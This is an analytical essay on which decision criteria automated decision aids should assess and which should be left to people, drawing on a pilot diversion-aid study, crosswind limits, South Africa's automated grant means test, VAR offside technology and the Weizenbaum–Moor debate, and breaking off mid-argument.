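# Hard facts and soft factors: which decision criteria an AI system should assess and which it should leave to people

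## The question: which criteria should a decision aid assess?

A decision aid is a system that assesses options for a person, or decides in that person's place. Banks use them for loan applications, public agencies use them to assess claims and risks, and researchers are developing them for airline cockpits. Most of these decisions depend on several different kinds of considerations. For example, a loan applicant's income appears on a payslip, but no document shows how much hardship the family could bear if they couldn't repay the loan. Anyone who designs, buys or audits a decision aid has to decide which considerations the software should assess and which it should leave to the user.

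Airline pilots face a small version of this problem when a flight cannot reach its destination and they have to choose another airport, which they call a diversion. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) built a prototype aid for diversions, tested it with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator and interviewed them afterwards. Two of the pilots, identified only as C8 and B2, wanted opposite things from it.

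C8 wanted the aid to assess only hard facts, such as wind and fuel. She said a pilot still has to consider where the airline wants the aircraft to go and which airports the crew knows, and that including these factors in the aid would be "a bit like taking the decision away". B2 thought the aid should also assess how serious the incident is for the people on board and for the aircraft, and recognise when a landing is acceptable "even if I am now busting a limit".

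Two interview remarks cannot show which design is safer, and the two pilots had used different versions of the aid. C8, a first officer with 580 flight hours and no diversions, had flown with a version that highlighted possible problems at each airport but never recommended one. B2, a first officer with 4,000 hours and four diversions, had flown with a version without AI, and the researchers asked his group which AI features they would like. He was therefore describing a feature he wanted, while she was setting limits on an aid she had just tried. Both had a point. The pilot is responsible for the landing, and an aid that scores the airline's wishes already makes part of the pilot's judgment. But four pilots in the same interviews said that an aid could also correct human error, for instance by drawing attention to good airports that crews know less well, and familiarity is one of the factors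 C8 wanted to keep out of the aid.

### Terms

The *operator* is the person who uses the aid and is responsible for the decision (here a pilot, elsewhere a caseworker or a loan officer). A *criterion* is a consideration the operator or the aid uses to compare options. A *hard fact* is a criterion, such as fuel remaining on arrival, whose value people can measure or look up, so that competent people would agree on it. A *soft factor* is a criterion that calls for judgement because nobody has measured it, its importance changes from case to case, or its assessment depends on what one thinks matters.

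C8's examples show that the boundary between hard and soft criteria needs some care. Wind does change, sometimes in the half hour before landing, so she presumably meant that it does not change with the person looking at it. She counted the airline's wishes as soft, but they become close to a hard fact once the crew calls the company and asks. How much those wishes should count when a passenger is ill remains soft.

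Hard facts also need clear definitions. Pilots in the study wanted to know whether the flying time included the approach, and whether the figure for fuel at the destination included the final reserve, which is the fuel an aircraft should still have in its tanks when it lands. Without clear definitions, two competent people can read the same number as different quantities.

### Measuring, setting the limit and weighing

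Asking whether the aid "assesses" a criterion is therefore too coarse. For any criterion, somebody has to do three jobs:

- *Measuring* means finding the criterion's value for each option. How strong is the crosswind at Geneva?
- *Setting the limit* means fixing the level at which that value counts as acceptable or unacceptable. How much crosswind is too much?
- *Weighing* means deciding how much the criterion counts against the others. Is a strong crosswind worse than ten more minutes in the air?

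In the versions of the prototype that made recommendations, all three jobs sat inside one line of arithmetic. The software gave each airport a score, which was a weighted sum of subscores, one for each criterion. A subscore fell steeply when an airport missed a limit and rose more gently when the airport had margin to spare. In symbols:

$$S(a) = \sum_i w_i \, f_i\big(x_i(a), \ell_i\big)$$

Here $x_i(a)$ is the measured value of criterion $i$ at airport $a$, $\ell_i$ is the limit, $f_i$ is the function that turns the value and the limit into a subscore, and $w_i$ is the weight. Different parties can supply these quantities. In service, the measured values would come from weather reports and the aircraft's instruments. Zhang and colleagues tuned the scoring by hand and chose a set of limits for each type of emergency. Pilots could edit these limits, and they could also remove a criterion,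 which amounts to giving it a weight of zero.

Crosswind, the part of the wind that blows across the runway, shows how much the three jobs can differ. Measuring it is simple. A wind of speed $W$ at an angle $\theta$ to the runway has a crosswind component of $W \sin\theta$, so 20 knots at 53 degrees comes to about 16 knots. An airport's wind sensor and a few lines of code can do this, and probably no pilot would feel that it takes a decision away from them.

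The crosswind limit, by contrast, already depends on several parties. Airbus explains in a presentation on runway accidents that manufacturers fly their crosswind tests on a dry runway and rely on theoretical analysis for wet or contaminated ones. They publish the crosswind experienced in the tests as a "demonstrated" value, which they do not consider a limit. For runways under standing water, slush, snow or ice, SKYbrary's *Crosswind Landings*, a briefing note for flight crews, recommends a maximum based on the reported braking action or, if that is unavailable, on the friction or condition of the surface. Airlines also set their own maximums. EASA (2014), the European aviation safety agency, pointed out in a bulletin that training and experience significantly affect how well a pilot copes with a difficult crosswind. A limit that suits one crew may therefore be too high for another.

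NLR (2006), the Dutch aerospace laboratory, describes an accident that happened partly because the crew did not check the crosswind limit. The first officer took out the flight manual, but the captain was confident that the limit was 20 knots and signalled him to put it away. The manual's limit was 10 knots, because the runway was wet and the visibility along it was below 1,800 feet. After touchdown the crew lost directional control through a combination of high crosswind, a wet runway and strong reverse thrust that made the rudder less effective. One contributing cause, according to the investigators, was that the crew continued the approach although the crosswind exceeded the airline's own maximum.

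An invented example shows how such a mistake would affect a scoring formula. Suppose the subscore for crosswind is the margin below the limit in knots, tripled when the margin is negative. A crosswind of 16 knots then scores +4 against a limit of 20 and −18 against a limit of 10, even though the wind measurement is the same and accurate in both cases. The accident is a good argument for having software look up the published limit, because people may rely on memory and disregard the manual, but not for letting software decide what the limit should be.

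Criteria have to be weighed against each other when no airport is good on every count. An emergency can change the limit for a criterion. Zhang and colleagues note that 16 knots of crosswind may be of little concern on an ordinary day but critical after an engine failure, and their prototype could highlight the crosswind once the pilot had selected that type of emergency. B2 meant a different case, in which the limit stays the same but somebody decides to exceed it by landing because staying in the air would be worse.

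Seen this way, the two pilots disagreed less than it first appears. C8 was talking about which criteria the aid should take in, while B2 was talking mainly about when to relax a limit on a hard fact. An engineer could build an aid that never scores the airline's wishes or the crew's familiarity with an airport, as C8 asked, but still warns when a situation is grave enough to justify landing one knot over the limit. C8 might well object to that aid too, because the gravity of an emergency is a soft factor. But the disagreement would then be about only one of the aid's jobs and a few criteria, and pilots, airlines and regulators could debate that narrower question.

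Designers who adopt C8's position without her version of the display can also give soft factors zero weight without meaning to. This happens if an aid assesses only hard facts but still ranks the airports, because the airline's wishes and the crew's familiarity then have no effect on the ranking. Her version avoided this because it never ranked airports by merit and listed them by flying time unless the pilot chose another column.

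The same separation works outside aviation. A lender's software can read an applicant's income from bank statements, a credit committee can set the minimum income, and a loan officer can decide how far a recent illness excuses a missed payment.

### The older question: dividing tasks and stages

Engineers have long asked what work to give to machines, usually with whole tasks in mind. The classic answer is in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Frick and colleagues, 1951), a report by ten psychologists that lists what people and machines each did better at the time. People were better at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after years, reasoning inductively (from cases to a general principle) and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and forcefully, doing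 repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deducing and computing, and doing many things at once.

Their account of judgement is close to what pilots mean by it. When an experienced air traffic controller faces an emergency unlike any earlier one, he draws on similar cases he has seen or heard about. They wrote that nobody had yet built that ability into a machine, but that they could not foresee what machines might do in the future.

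The caution was wise, since machine learning has brought inductive reasoning to computers, as de Winter and Dodou (2011) acknowledge in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. They also quote Fitts, who eleven years after the report called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". They still defend the list as a rough description of what engineers do, which is to automate a function when the machine surpasses the person.

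The list leaves judgement to people because they are better at it, so it gives no reason to leave soft factors to them once a machine judges better. de Winter and Dodou also quote Fitts's later view that failure to build a machine as good as a person at some function shows only how little psychologists understand that function. On that view, the set of functions left to people can only shrink. C8 had a different reason. She worried about losing the decision, and a more accurate machine would not ease that worry.

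In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work more finely, into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. For example, an aid might gather all the weather reports in a region and leave the flying entirely to the crew. They also stressed that automation changes the work people do as well as reducing it.

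Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that a designer who thinks the operator unreliable tries to remove the operator, but leaves that person with whatever the designer could not think how to automate. The result can be "an arbitrary collection of tasks" with little support for any of them. Her examples came mostly from process plants, with some from the flight deck. Taking away the easy parts of a job can also make the hard parts harder, because the easy parts kept the operator informed. She observed that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the point for supervisors in general, who without skill would not know what they were looking at.

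Soft factors can easily become this sort of leftover when the designer automates every criterion that has a data feed and leaves the rest to the pilot's judgement. Whether a familiar airport is worth ten extra minutes depends on the wind, the runway and the fuel, and a pilot who has not followed those has little to judge with. C8's division can still be defended if somebody chose it for a reason and the display keeps the pilot informed of the facts. B2's wish raises a different problem, which Bainbridge also warned about. She asked how a human monitor can tell which of the computer's decisions to accept if engineers brought it in because human judgement is inadequate for the decision.

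She also reported a growing view that giving each side the tasks it does best was no longer enough, because this ignores how person and computer work together. That problem is greater when a single decision is divided between them. The 1951 list would assign the choice of a diversion airport to one side or the other, and the four-stage model treats analysis as one stage, whatever the criterion. Neither scheme divides a decision by criterion. With such a division, the aid may assess wind and fuel while the pilot assesses the airline's wishes during the same analysis, and somebody then has to combine the two assessments to choose an airport.

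Someone deciding which criteria to leave to people can first sort the criteria by what makes them soft, then ask whether a machine may choose between values at all, and check which judgements the law reserves for a person. The next steps are to review the evidence on whether people or machines judge better, consider how to combine their judgements, and look at safeguards that keep operators thinking about what the aid leaves out. The last step is to ask whether AI systems can now assess soft factors themselves, because the answer may again change which criteria should be left to people.

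## Sorting criteria: unmeasured, context-dependent and value-laden factors

A criterion can be soft because it hasn't been measured, because its importance changes with context, or because people disagree about the values involved. Each cause needs a different remedy. A designer who treats all soft factors alike will leave operators to guess at facts a database could supply, and will collect data on disputes that data cannot settle. Three questions help to tell the causes apart, and the designer should ask all three about every criterion because more than one cause can apply.

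### Three questions for each criterion

*Is there a reliable measurement?* If there isn't, the designer should find out whether anyone could collect the data and at what cost. The crew's familiarity with an airport, which pilot C8 wanted to keep out of the aid, is partly a problem of missing data. An airline's records could show how often and how recently each pilot has landed there. Until somebody collects those records, the pilots have to assess their familiarity themselves.

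One sorting criterion is whether a factor matters equally in every case. Familiarity with an airport probably matters little when the airport is large and the day is clear, but a great deal at night among mountains. The aid can store the value of such a factor, but the operator needs a way to indicate when it applies. The diversion prototype had such a control, since pilots selected the type of emergency and the software changed its limits to match. That works when designers can list the relevant circumstances in advance. Otherwise, the operator has to be able to include or exclude the factor.

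A factor is value-laden if people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about it. Two loan officers may accept the same figures for an applicant's income, illness and chance of repaying, and still differ on how much hardship the bank may risk causing. More data will not settle that disagreement. Somebody has to decide who has authority over the value judgment, and that might be the applicant, the loan officer, the bank's board or a legislature.

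A designer can test the third question by giving several competent people the same complete file, asking each for a decision separately, and asking those who disagree what further fact would change their minds. If they can name one, the disagreement is at least partly about facts, and the designer should go back to the first question. If they can't, it is probably about values. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the panel may share a value that other people reject. For example, ten credit managers might agree on how much hardship is tolerable, while their borrowers might disagree with all of them.

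The table applies the questions to some of the criteria discussed so far. The answers are judgements too, and an airline or a bank might fill in some cells differently.

| Criterion | Reliable measurement? | Same importance in every case? | Disagreement despite the same facts? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel on arrival | Yes, as an estimate | Nearly | Some, about how much margin is enough | The aid calculates it; the regulator and airline set the minimum |
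| Crew's familiarity with the airport | Not yet, but records would help | No | Little | Collect landing records; let the crew say when familiarity matters |
| Airline's wishes | Yes, once the crew asks | No | Yes, for instance when a passenger is ill | Settle in advance who may overrule the airline |
| Hardship a family could bear | In part, from income and debts | No | Yes | Collect the facts; decide who sets the acceptable level |

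### Forecasts and limits

Even the first row of the table contains an estimate and a choice. A crew that picks an airport half an hour before landing has only a report of the current wind there and a forecast for the time of arrival. Similarly, a lender has a payslip showing last month's income, but the loan depends on income over the next few years. When an aid compares such a number with a limit, it will sometimes be wrong, and whoever sets the limit chooses which kind of error will be more common.

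An invented example shows the trade-off between false alarms and misses. Suppose the crosswind exceeded an airline's 20-knot limit in 100 of 1,000 past arrivals. The airline wants the aid to use the forecast to warn crews in advance. If the aid warns about an airport where the wind turns out to be acceptable (a false alarm), the crew may fly further than necessary. If it gives no warning and the wind turns out to be too strong (a miss), the crew may have to divert again with less fuel.

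| Aid warns when the forecast crosswind is | Warnings | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 20 knots | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| 18 knots or more | 150 | 75 | 25 |
| 14 knots or more | 300 | 207 | 7 |

The forecasts are equally accurate in all three rows. Moving the warning level from 18 knots to 14 prevents 18 misses and adds 132 false alarms. Whether that is a good bargain depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Call that ratio $c$. If $p$ is the probability that the wind will exceed the limit, staying silent has an expected cost of $pc$ and warning has an expected cost of $1-p$, so the aid should warn when

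$$p > \frac{1}{1+c}$$

An airline that thinks a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm should warn when the probability is above about 17%. One that thinks it is ten times as bad should warn above about 9%. In the example, the wind exceeded the limit in 18 of the 150 arrivals with a forecast between 14 and 17 knots, or 12%. The first airline should therefore start warning at a forecast of 18 knots, and the second at 14. Weather records can be used to estimate the probability $p$, but not $c$, how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm.

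Philosophers of science call this problem *inductive risk*, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Richard Rudner, 1953) gives the classic argument that scientists make value judgements as part of doing science. Rudner reasoned that because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, we would want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

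Richard Jeffrey (1956) replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists need not accept or reject a hypothesis. They can assign it a probability and leave users to combine that with their own values. He added that no single standard of proof could be right, because the same hypothesis may bear on many decisions in which mistakes have very different consequences. This is a strong point about decision aids, since a warning level of 18 knots might suit a crew with two hours of fuel and be wrong for a crew with twenty minutes. On Jeffrey's view, the aid should display "12% chance of exceeding the limit" and let the crew decide whether that risk is too high.

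Rudner had anticipated this objection, and answered that the statement "the probability is 12%" is itself a hypothesis, which the scientist has to accept on incomplete evidence. His answer is not decisive, because a person can hold a degree of belief without first accepting a second claim about it. Heather Douglas (2000) gave a stronger answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, using studies of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed tumours. They had to choose how to classify borderline slides, and counting them as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous than leaving them out does. Scientists make such choices before anyone calculates a probability, so reporting the probability does not hand the choices over to the user.

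The crosswind example involves a similar choice. Somebody had to decide whether a gust of 22 knots lasting a few seconds counts as exceeding a limit of 20. If it does, more than 100 of the arrivals might count, which would raise the 12%. A pilot who sees only the percentage cannot tell which definition was used.

Jeffrey's proposal is still worth following where it is practical, because it leaves the choice of $c$ to a person who knows the fuel state and the passengers. But a crew with a failed engine does not have the time or attention to weigh a dozen percentages, and a designer who colours some of them red to help has set a limit again. Where operators have no time to use probabilities, a named body should set the limit and publish how many errors of each kind it expects. In either case, the designer should record upstream choices, such as the one about gusts.

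### When a proxy replaces a judgement

When a criterion is unmeasured, designers often measure something close to it, called a *proxy*. The number of times a pilot has landed at an airport is a fairly good proxy for familiarity with it, although a pilot who landed there twenty times before the runways were rebuilt may know it less well than the count suggests. A proxy can make a soft factor look like a hard fact, so that nobody thinks a judgement is still necessary.

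South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults who could not support themselves, and it now pays R370 a month. Applicants must have "insufficient means", which the regulations define as receiving no income or financial support, with a monthly threshold of R624. In January 2025, in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, the High Court in Pretoria held that several of the regulations were unconstitutional, including those that authorised automated vetting. The judge, Twala (2025), examined two checks, which the regulations call a "proxy means test".

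One check compared applicants with government databases, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. The South African Social Security Agency treated a person's presence in one of these as a sign of income or other support, without verifying why they were listed. Both sides in the case accepted that the databases were unreliable because the state did not update them regularly. The applicants cited a 2021 report in which a university research unit found that the unemployment data were one to two years old. The unit estimated that the system wrongly rejected about 35% of eligible people, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. This estimate predates the 2022 regulations under which the bank check prevailed whenever the two checks disagreed.

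The bank check treated applicants as having sufficient means if more than R624 had entered their account that month. But a deposit could be a temporary loan or money received on behalf of someone else rather than income, as a legal scholar points out in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). Twala noted that some applicants share an account with relatives. The check can presumably also miss income, since cash wages may never reach a bank.

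The system made two inferences from one accurate number. It treated a deposit as proof of income, and one month's income as proof that a person could support themselves. The judge ruled that "income" means money received regularly from work, business or investments, and that "financial support" means other regular money that the recipient has a legal right to receive. Software could check whether payments were regular by reading several months of statements. But somebody usually has to ask what a payment was for, and whether the recipient had a right to it is a legal question.

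The state's best argument was about scale. The National Treasury told the High Court that no other method could prove individual income as reliably. At the appeal hearing, the agency's lawyer said the system held about 15 million people and that human processing would cause "administrative paralysis" (Damons, 2026, *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). He conceded that outdated databases could wrongly exclude applicants, but said they could appeal and have the information corrected. But the regulations before the High Court barred applicants from submitting new evidence on appeal, and the state had conceded in that court that the procedure was too narrow. An applicant whose cousin had sent money for a funeral therefore had no good way to explain the deposit.

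Having 15 million bank records to check is a good reason to use software, but a weaker reason to treat its findings as final. Twala did not object to the agency asking applicants how much money they had received, including gifts, because it could then exclude whatever was not income. A better design might have software find the deposits, applicants explain the unusual ones and officials check a sample. This would cost more than the present system and let some fraud through, so it would also involve a trade-off between false alarms and misses.

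The government used a limit of R595 in appeals in 2021, set a general limit of R350 in April 2022, and raised it to R624 that August after a legal challenge. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, when the government also moved to online-only applications. Applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million between the same months, and about 69% succeeded in each, so the figures do not show how many people the lower limit itself excluded.

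When the government adopted the R624 threshold, it matched the food poverty line. By 2023 the line had risen to R760, but the threshold had not changed. Better bank data could not settle whether the threshold should have changed, because people who agree on every income and budget figure may still disagree about how poor a person must be to receive help. The judge held the threshold invalid and left it to the minister to set a new one. The minister had to take poverty lines and the cost of living into account.

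The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the court had still not ruled on 25 November, when about 8 million people were receiving the grant. The court may overturn the High Court's findings, but the gap between a deposit and an income will remain either way.

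### Offside: one rule with a measured part and a judged part

Football's offside rule clearly separates measurement from judgement. *Laws of the Game 2026/27* (2026), from the International Football Association Board (IFAB), states that being in an offside position is not an offence. A player is in that position when past the halfway line and closer to the other team's goal line than both the ball and the second-last opponent, who is usually the last one in front of the goalkeeper. Having only a head or a foot that far forward is enough. The referee penalises the player only for becoming involved in play, for example by touching the ball, clearly blocking an opponent's view of it or challenging for it.

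Whether a player is in an offside position is a hard fact only because the board settled several questions first. Arms do not count, and an arm begins level with the bottom of the armpit. A player level with the second-last opponent is onside. The moment that counts is usually when the team-mate playing the ball first touches it. Cameras could not measure offside to the centimetre without such definitions.

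IFAB's protocol for video assistant referees, the officials who check replays, makes the same division. For "factual" decisions, such as a player's position, the referee can usually rely on the video official's information alone. For "subjective" decisions, such as interference at offside, the referee should normally review the footage on the screen beside the pitch. Slow motion is generally used for facts, and normal speed for matters such as the intensity of a foul. The referee makes the final decision in both cases.

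Automation at the 2026 World Cup had nearly the same limit. According to FIFA's *Faster offside decisions, more stable referee body cams and more analysis opportunities* (2026), organisers scanned every player in 3D and installed 16 tracking cameras in each stadium, and the system reported clear offsides directly to the officials on the pitch. At the 2022 tournament, this information had gone to the video official first. FIFA's director of innovation stressed that the new system assessed only position and would not determine whether an offside player who never touched the ball had interfered with play.

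Complete Sports' *FIFA to use new VAR technology at 2026 World Cup* (2026), citing the BBC, reported that assistant referees would receive an audio signal when a player was more than 10 centimetres offside, down from 50 centimetres in earlier trials. The lower threshold lets assistants stop more offside attacks early, and FIFA wanted quicker flags partly because players can get hurt while play continues. But it also leaves less room for measurement error, and a wrong flag can end an onside attack. Assistants would still decide when to raise the flag and could keep it down if the system seemed to be malfunctioning.

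Measurement can also answer part of a question that seems to be wholly one of judgement. The tracking data produced a 3D reconstruction of the match, in which the video official could check whether an attacker had stood between the goalkeeper and the ball. The referee still had to judge whether the attacker "clearly" obstructed the goalkeeper's line of sight, but with less guesswork about where everyone stood.

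### Scoring a whole task

After sorting the criteria, a designer might add up the answers to decide how much of the task to automate. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tried something similar with whole tasks. Their paper, *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, presents a rubric for choosing between three arrangements. In *automation*, the AI completes the task; in *augmentation*, it informs a person who decides; and in *collaboration*, the two go back and forth until they reach a decision.

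The rubric has 18 criteria, which cover the task, its effects on workers and the reasons for wanting AI. Analysts answer questions such as whether the task needs knowledge that is hard to write down, how much it varies from one instance to the next, and whether a mistake would have serious consequences. An answer that favours automation scores 0, one that favours keeping a person involved scores 2, and one that favours collaboration scores 4. The researchers multiplied each score by a weight between 1 and 3 and added the results.

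They tried this on nine scientific tasks, using interviews with 24 experts. Photographing biological specimens had the lowest score, 16, which made it a candidate for automation. Five tasks scored between 24 and 30 and suited augmentation. The three that scored 35 seemed best suited to collaboration, including choosing the next set of experimental conditions for growing protein crystals. The order is plausible, since routine tasks scored low and uncertain ones high, but nobody tested whether the recommended arrangements would work better.

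Filling in the rubric also took judgement. Two researchers reviewed each task, and they gave opposite answers on about 20% of the scores. On another 15%, one chose "medium" and the other chose "low" or "high". They resolved the opposite answers through discussion and averaged the milder differences. A designer who uses the three questions above should expect similar disagreements, and would benefit from having at least two people answer them separately.

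Irons and colleagues doubted that the criteria can simply be summed, because they interact and because a single criterion may override all the rest. A worker's need to stay aware of the situation, for example, matters differently depending on which part of the task the AI takes over. And if there is a social or ethical reason to keep a person in charge, they wrote, full automation may never be an option, whatever the other scores are.

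Under this scoring scheme, the total can favor automation even when people have a strong reason against it. A "yes" to the question about social or ethical reasons is worth 2 points with a weight of 2, so it adds 4 to the total. If there were such a reason to have humans photograph the specimens, perhaps because a community regarded them as sacred, the score would rise from 16 to 20. That is still below the next task's 24 and would still favor automation. An analyst who considers such a reason decisive should therefore ask about it before adding up the scores.

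## Can choices between values be left to a machine?

Some people think a machine should not choose between values at all, whatever the score on a rubric. Philosophers and computer scientists have defended this view since the 1970s. Some of their arguments concern ability, as the 1951 list did, and no longer apply if engineers give the machine the ability it lacks. Others concern authority (the choice belongs to certain people) or responsibility (people owe it to someone to make the choice themselves). A designer who leaves a criterion to the operator should know which kind of reason applies, because a reason based on ability must be retested whenever the software improves.

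### Weizenbaum's objection and Moor's reply

Joseph Weizenbaum was the computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he accepted that computers might reach correct decisions in law or psychiatry. He still thought nobody should give them such work, because they would decide "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". His argument can be set out like this:

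1. A judge or psychiatrist must decide on a basis that human beings can accept.
2. Whatever intelligence a computer has is alien to human concerns, so human beings should never accept its basis for deciding.
3. So nobody should give computers judicial or psychiatric decisions, even those they would get right.

James Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, argued against the second step. Weizenbaum had compared the computer to an outsider in a foreign culture. Moor answered that this confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. A visiting doctor may understand an illness better than anyone in the community, and a computer may be good at choosing treatments for infections even though it never gets one.

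He also complained that "bases" could mean two things. If the word means the computer's internal workings, Weizenbaum had not shown why a person must reject a good decision just because something unlike a brain produced it. If it means the justifications a computer could offer, nobody can rule out good ones in advance. A computer might cite detailed precedents to support a sentence, or instructive clinical observations to support a diagnosis.

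Moor treats a computer's competence at a task as an empirical question, and the evidence needed to answer it depends on the standards for the task. Under *clear standards*, people can classify every decision, or series of decisions, as correct or incorrect. If someone keeps picking winning horses, for example, it hardly matters that he can't explain how. Under *fuzzy standards*, at least some decisions resist that classification, so justifications matter more. Since nobody can count how many of a professor's grades were correct, a colleague can assess them by checking the reasons for each one.

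Many decisions fall between these extremes, and a single decision can contain both kinds of question. A bank can see clearly whether a borrower repays, but it is much less clear whether the bank was right to risk the family's hardship. A flight crew can check whether the crosswind stayed within the limit, but they can't learn from a safe landing at a familiar airport whether going there was worth ten extra minutes in the air.

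Moor used MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on antibiotics, as an example of how a computer can be competent even when standards are fuzzy. It applied more than 200 if-then rules to laboratory results and patient details such as allergies, then recommended a treatment. Experts sometimes disagreed about the right treatment, so its record could not be perfectly clear, but doctors could ask the program how it had reached its conclusions. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

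MYCIN suited Moor's purpose unusually well because the rules it displayed as an explanation were the rules that had produced its advice. Software that generates its explanations separately could give an excellent justification for a decision it reached another way. A reader could tell that this decision was defensible, but would learn little about the next one. People rationalise too, so the problem does not establish Weizenbaum's claim that a computer's bases for decisions are *necessarily* unacceptable. But it does mean a tester should do more than read justifications. For example, if a lender's software cites an applicant's illness as the reason for leniency, the tester can remove the illness from the file and see whether the leniency disappears.

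Moor's reply is effective against the claim that a computer's reasons must be bad. Weizenbaum could answer that he cared less about how good the reasons were than about whose they were. That argument is about responsibility, so no test of competence can settle it. Philosophers have since developed it further.

### Three rules that Moor rejected and one that he kept

Moor next asked whether people should bar computers from some decisions, even if the computers could make them competently. He considered three tempting rules and found an objection to each.

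- *Computers should never make decisions that people want to make.* Nobody wants a computer to choose which shoe to put on first. But if a computer could make certain medical decisions far better than people, the lives saved could outweigh people's wish to make those decisions themselves.
- *Computers should never make decisions that people make more competently.* Some factory work and long space journeys may be so dull or dangerous that it is better to accept somewhat worse decisions and spare people the experience.
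- *Computers should never make decisions that people cannot override.* Suppose computers drive with far fewer deaths than people do, and accidents soar whenever people override them. There is then a strong case for removing the override.

Pilot C8 complained that a fuller aid would be like taking the decision away. Her complaint resembles the first rule. Moor would presumably tell her that her wish counts, but that enough extra safety could outweigh it.

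Moor's counterexamples show that the rules have exceptions, but not that they are bad defaults. The medical and driving examples also rely on a clear standard, since nearly everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better and anyone can count them. There is no such count for how much weight a bank should give a family's hardship, so a designer who wants to remove the loan officer's override can't defend the change the way Moor defends it for cars.

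In place of the three rules, Moor proposed asking in each situation whether a computer would serve people's goals and values better than a person would. That test led him to the one prohibition he accepted:

1. People should judge the use of a computer by how well it serves their goals and values.
2. There are no further goals or values by which to judge a decision about the basic ones.
3. People want computers to work for human ends.
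4. So computers should never decide what our basic goals and values should be, or the priorities among them.

In the second step, Moor explains why a good record elsewhere would not qualify a computer for this job. In the third, he gives the reason to refuse computers the job, which is that the ends are ours. Earlier in the paper, he distinguishes the ability to make decisions from the power to make them. Many people may be able to make a US president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power to. His prohibition concerns power, so it still applies when computers improve.

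Moor thought the prohibition would leave computers plenty to do, because people rarely change their basic goals. He imagined extreme violations, such as a computer that harms human welfare to promote the welfare of computers. But "the priorities among them" also covers much more ordinary cases. Every weight in a decision aid gives one consideration priority over another, and an aid that ranks airports or applicants needs weights.

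### Johnson's objection and authority over weights

Deborah Johnson (2025) suggests in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* that Moor's rule of keeping the choice of values away from computers is impossible to follow, because of the nature of values and how they are intertwined with computer decision making.

Lending offers plenty of support for her view. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, the philosopher Christine Susienka (2026) points out that developers must choose cut-offs and decide which factors are irrelevant and whether any deserve extra weight. A bank may care more about avoiding bad loans than about judging applicants accurately, and so accept software that turns away some people who would have repaid. The crosswind warnings involve a similar trade-off.

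Even if Johnson is right that no such program is free of values, that makes Moor's rule impossible to obey only if "deciding values" includes every step in which a computer applies one. A bank clerk who enforces the board's minimum income applies a value judgement that the board made and can change. Moor's rule can likewise be read as a rule about who has the final say over limits and weights. People keep that say if an identifiable person or body has accepted the weight, understands roughly what it does, and can change it.

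Weights that software learns are harder to fit into this account. Moor described Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which scored positions with a weighted formula, much as the diversion prototype scored airports. Over many games, the program learned which features of a position mattered, adjusted its weights and eventually beat a champion. It would be odd to say that the program chose its own values, because the rules of checkers define winning and the weights were only a means of winning.

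A lender could let software learn weights in the same way, with repayment as the target instead of winning. But a family can repay a loan by skipping meals, and the software would count that as a success. By choosing this target, the board would in effect give hardship a weight of zero without having decided to, and perhaps without having discussed it. Johnson's objection still applies here, because people can't exercise authority over a priority they don't know about.

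People can also attribute their own priorities to a computer. Moor imagined a company announcing that a computer had decided on a 20% layoff, when it had only worked out which 20% of the staff had the least seniority. Managers had chosen both the percentage and the criterion.

A workable version of Moor's rule would therefore require someone with authority over a conflict between values to see how a weight or limit affects realistic cases, and accept it, before it is used to settle that conflict. The lender could show its board a sample of approved families and what they would have left to live on after each repayment.

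That still leaves the question of who has the authority to choose. Binns, writing on algorithmic accountability, argues that reasonable people will always differ over the standards an algorithm should meet. He connects this to an old problem in political philosophy, which is how a democracy can set rules for everyone when its citizens reasonably disagree about the values behind them. A bank's board clearly has authority over the bank's money, but less clearly over how much hardship a borrower's children should bear. A legislature may have to set a minimum standard that no board can lower.

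### Judgement that nobody can write down

Another argument holds that machines cannot make moral judgements because nobody can write moral judgement down. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) used it against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person directing them. The legal philosopher John Danaher set out the argument on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2015), roughly as follows:

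1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can codify it, which means reducing it to a complete list of principles.
2. People cannot codify moral judgement.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

Support for the second step comes from John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy went further and held that moral reasoning does not need general principles.

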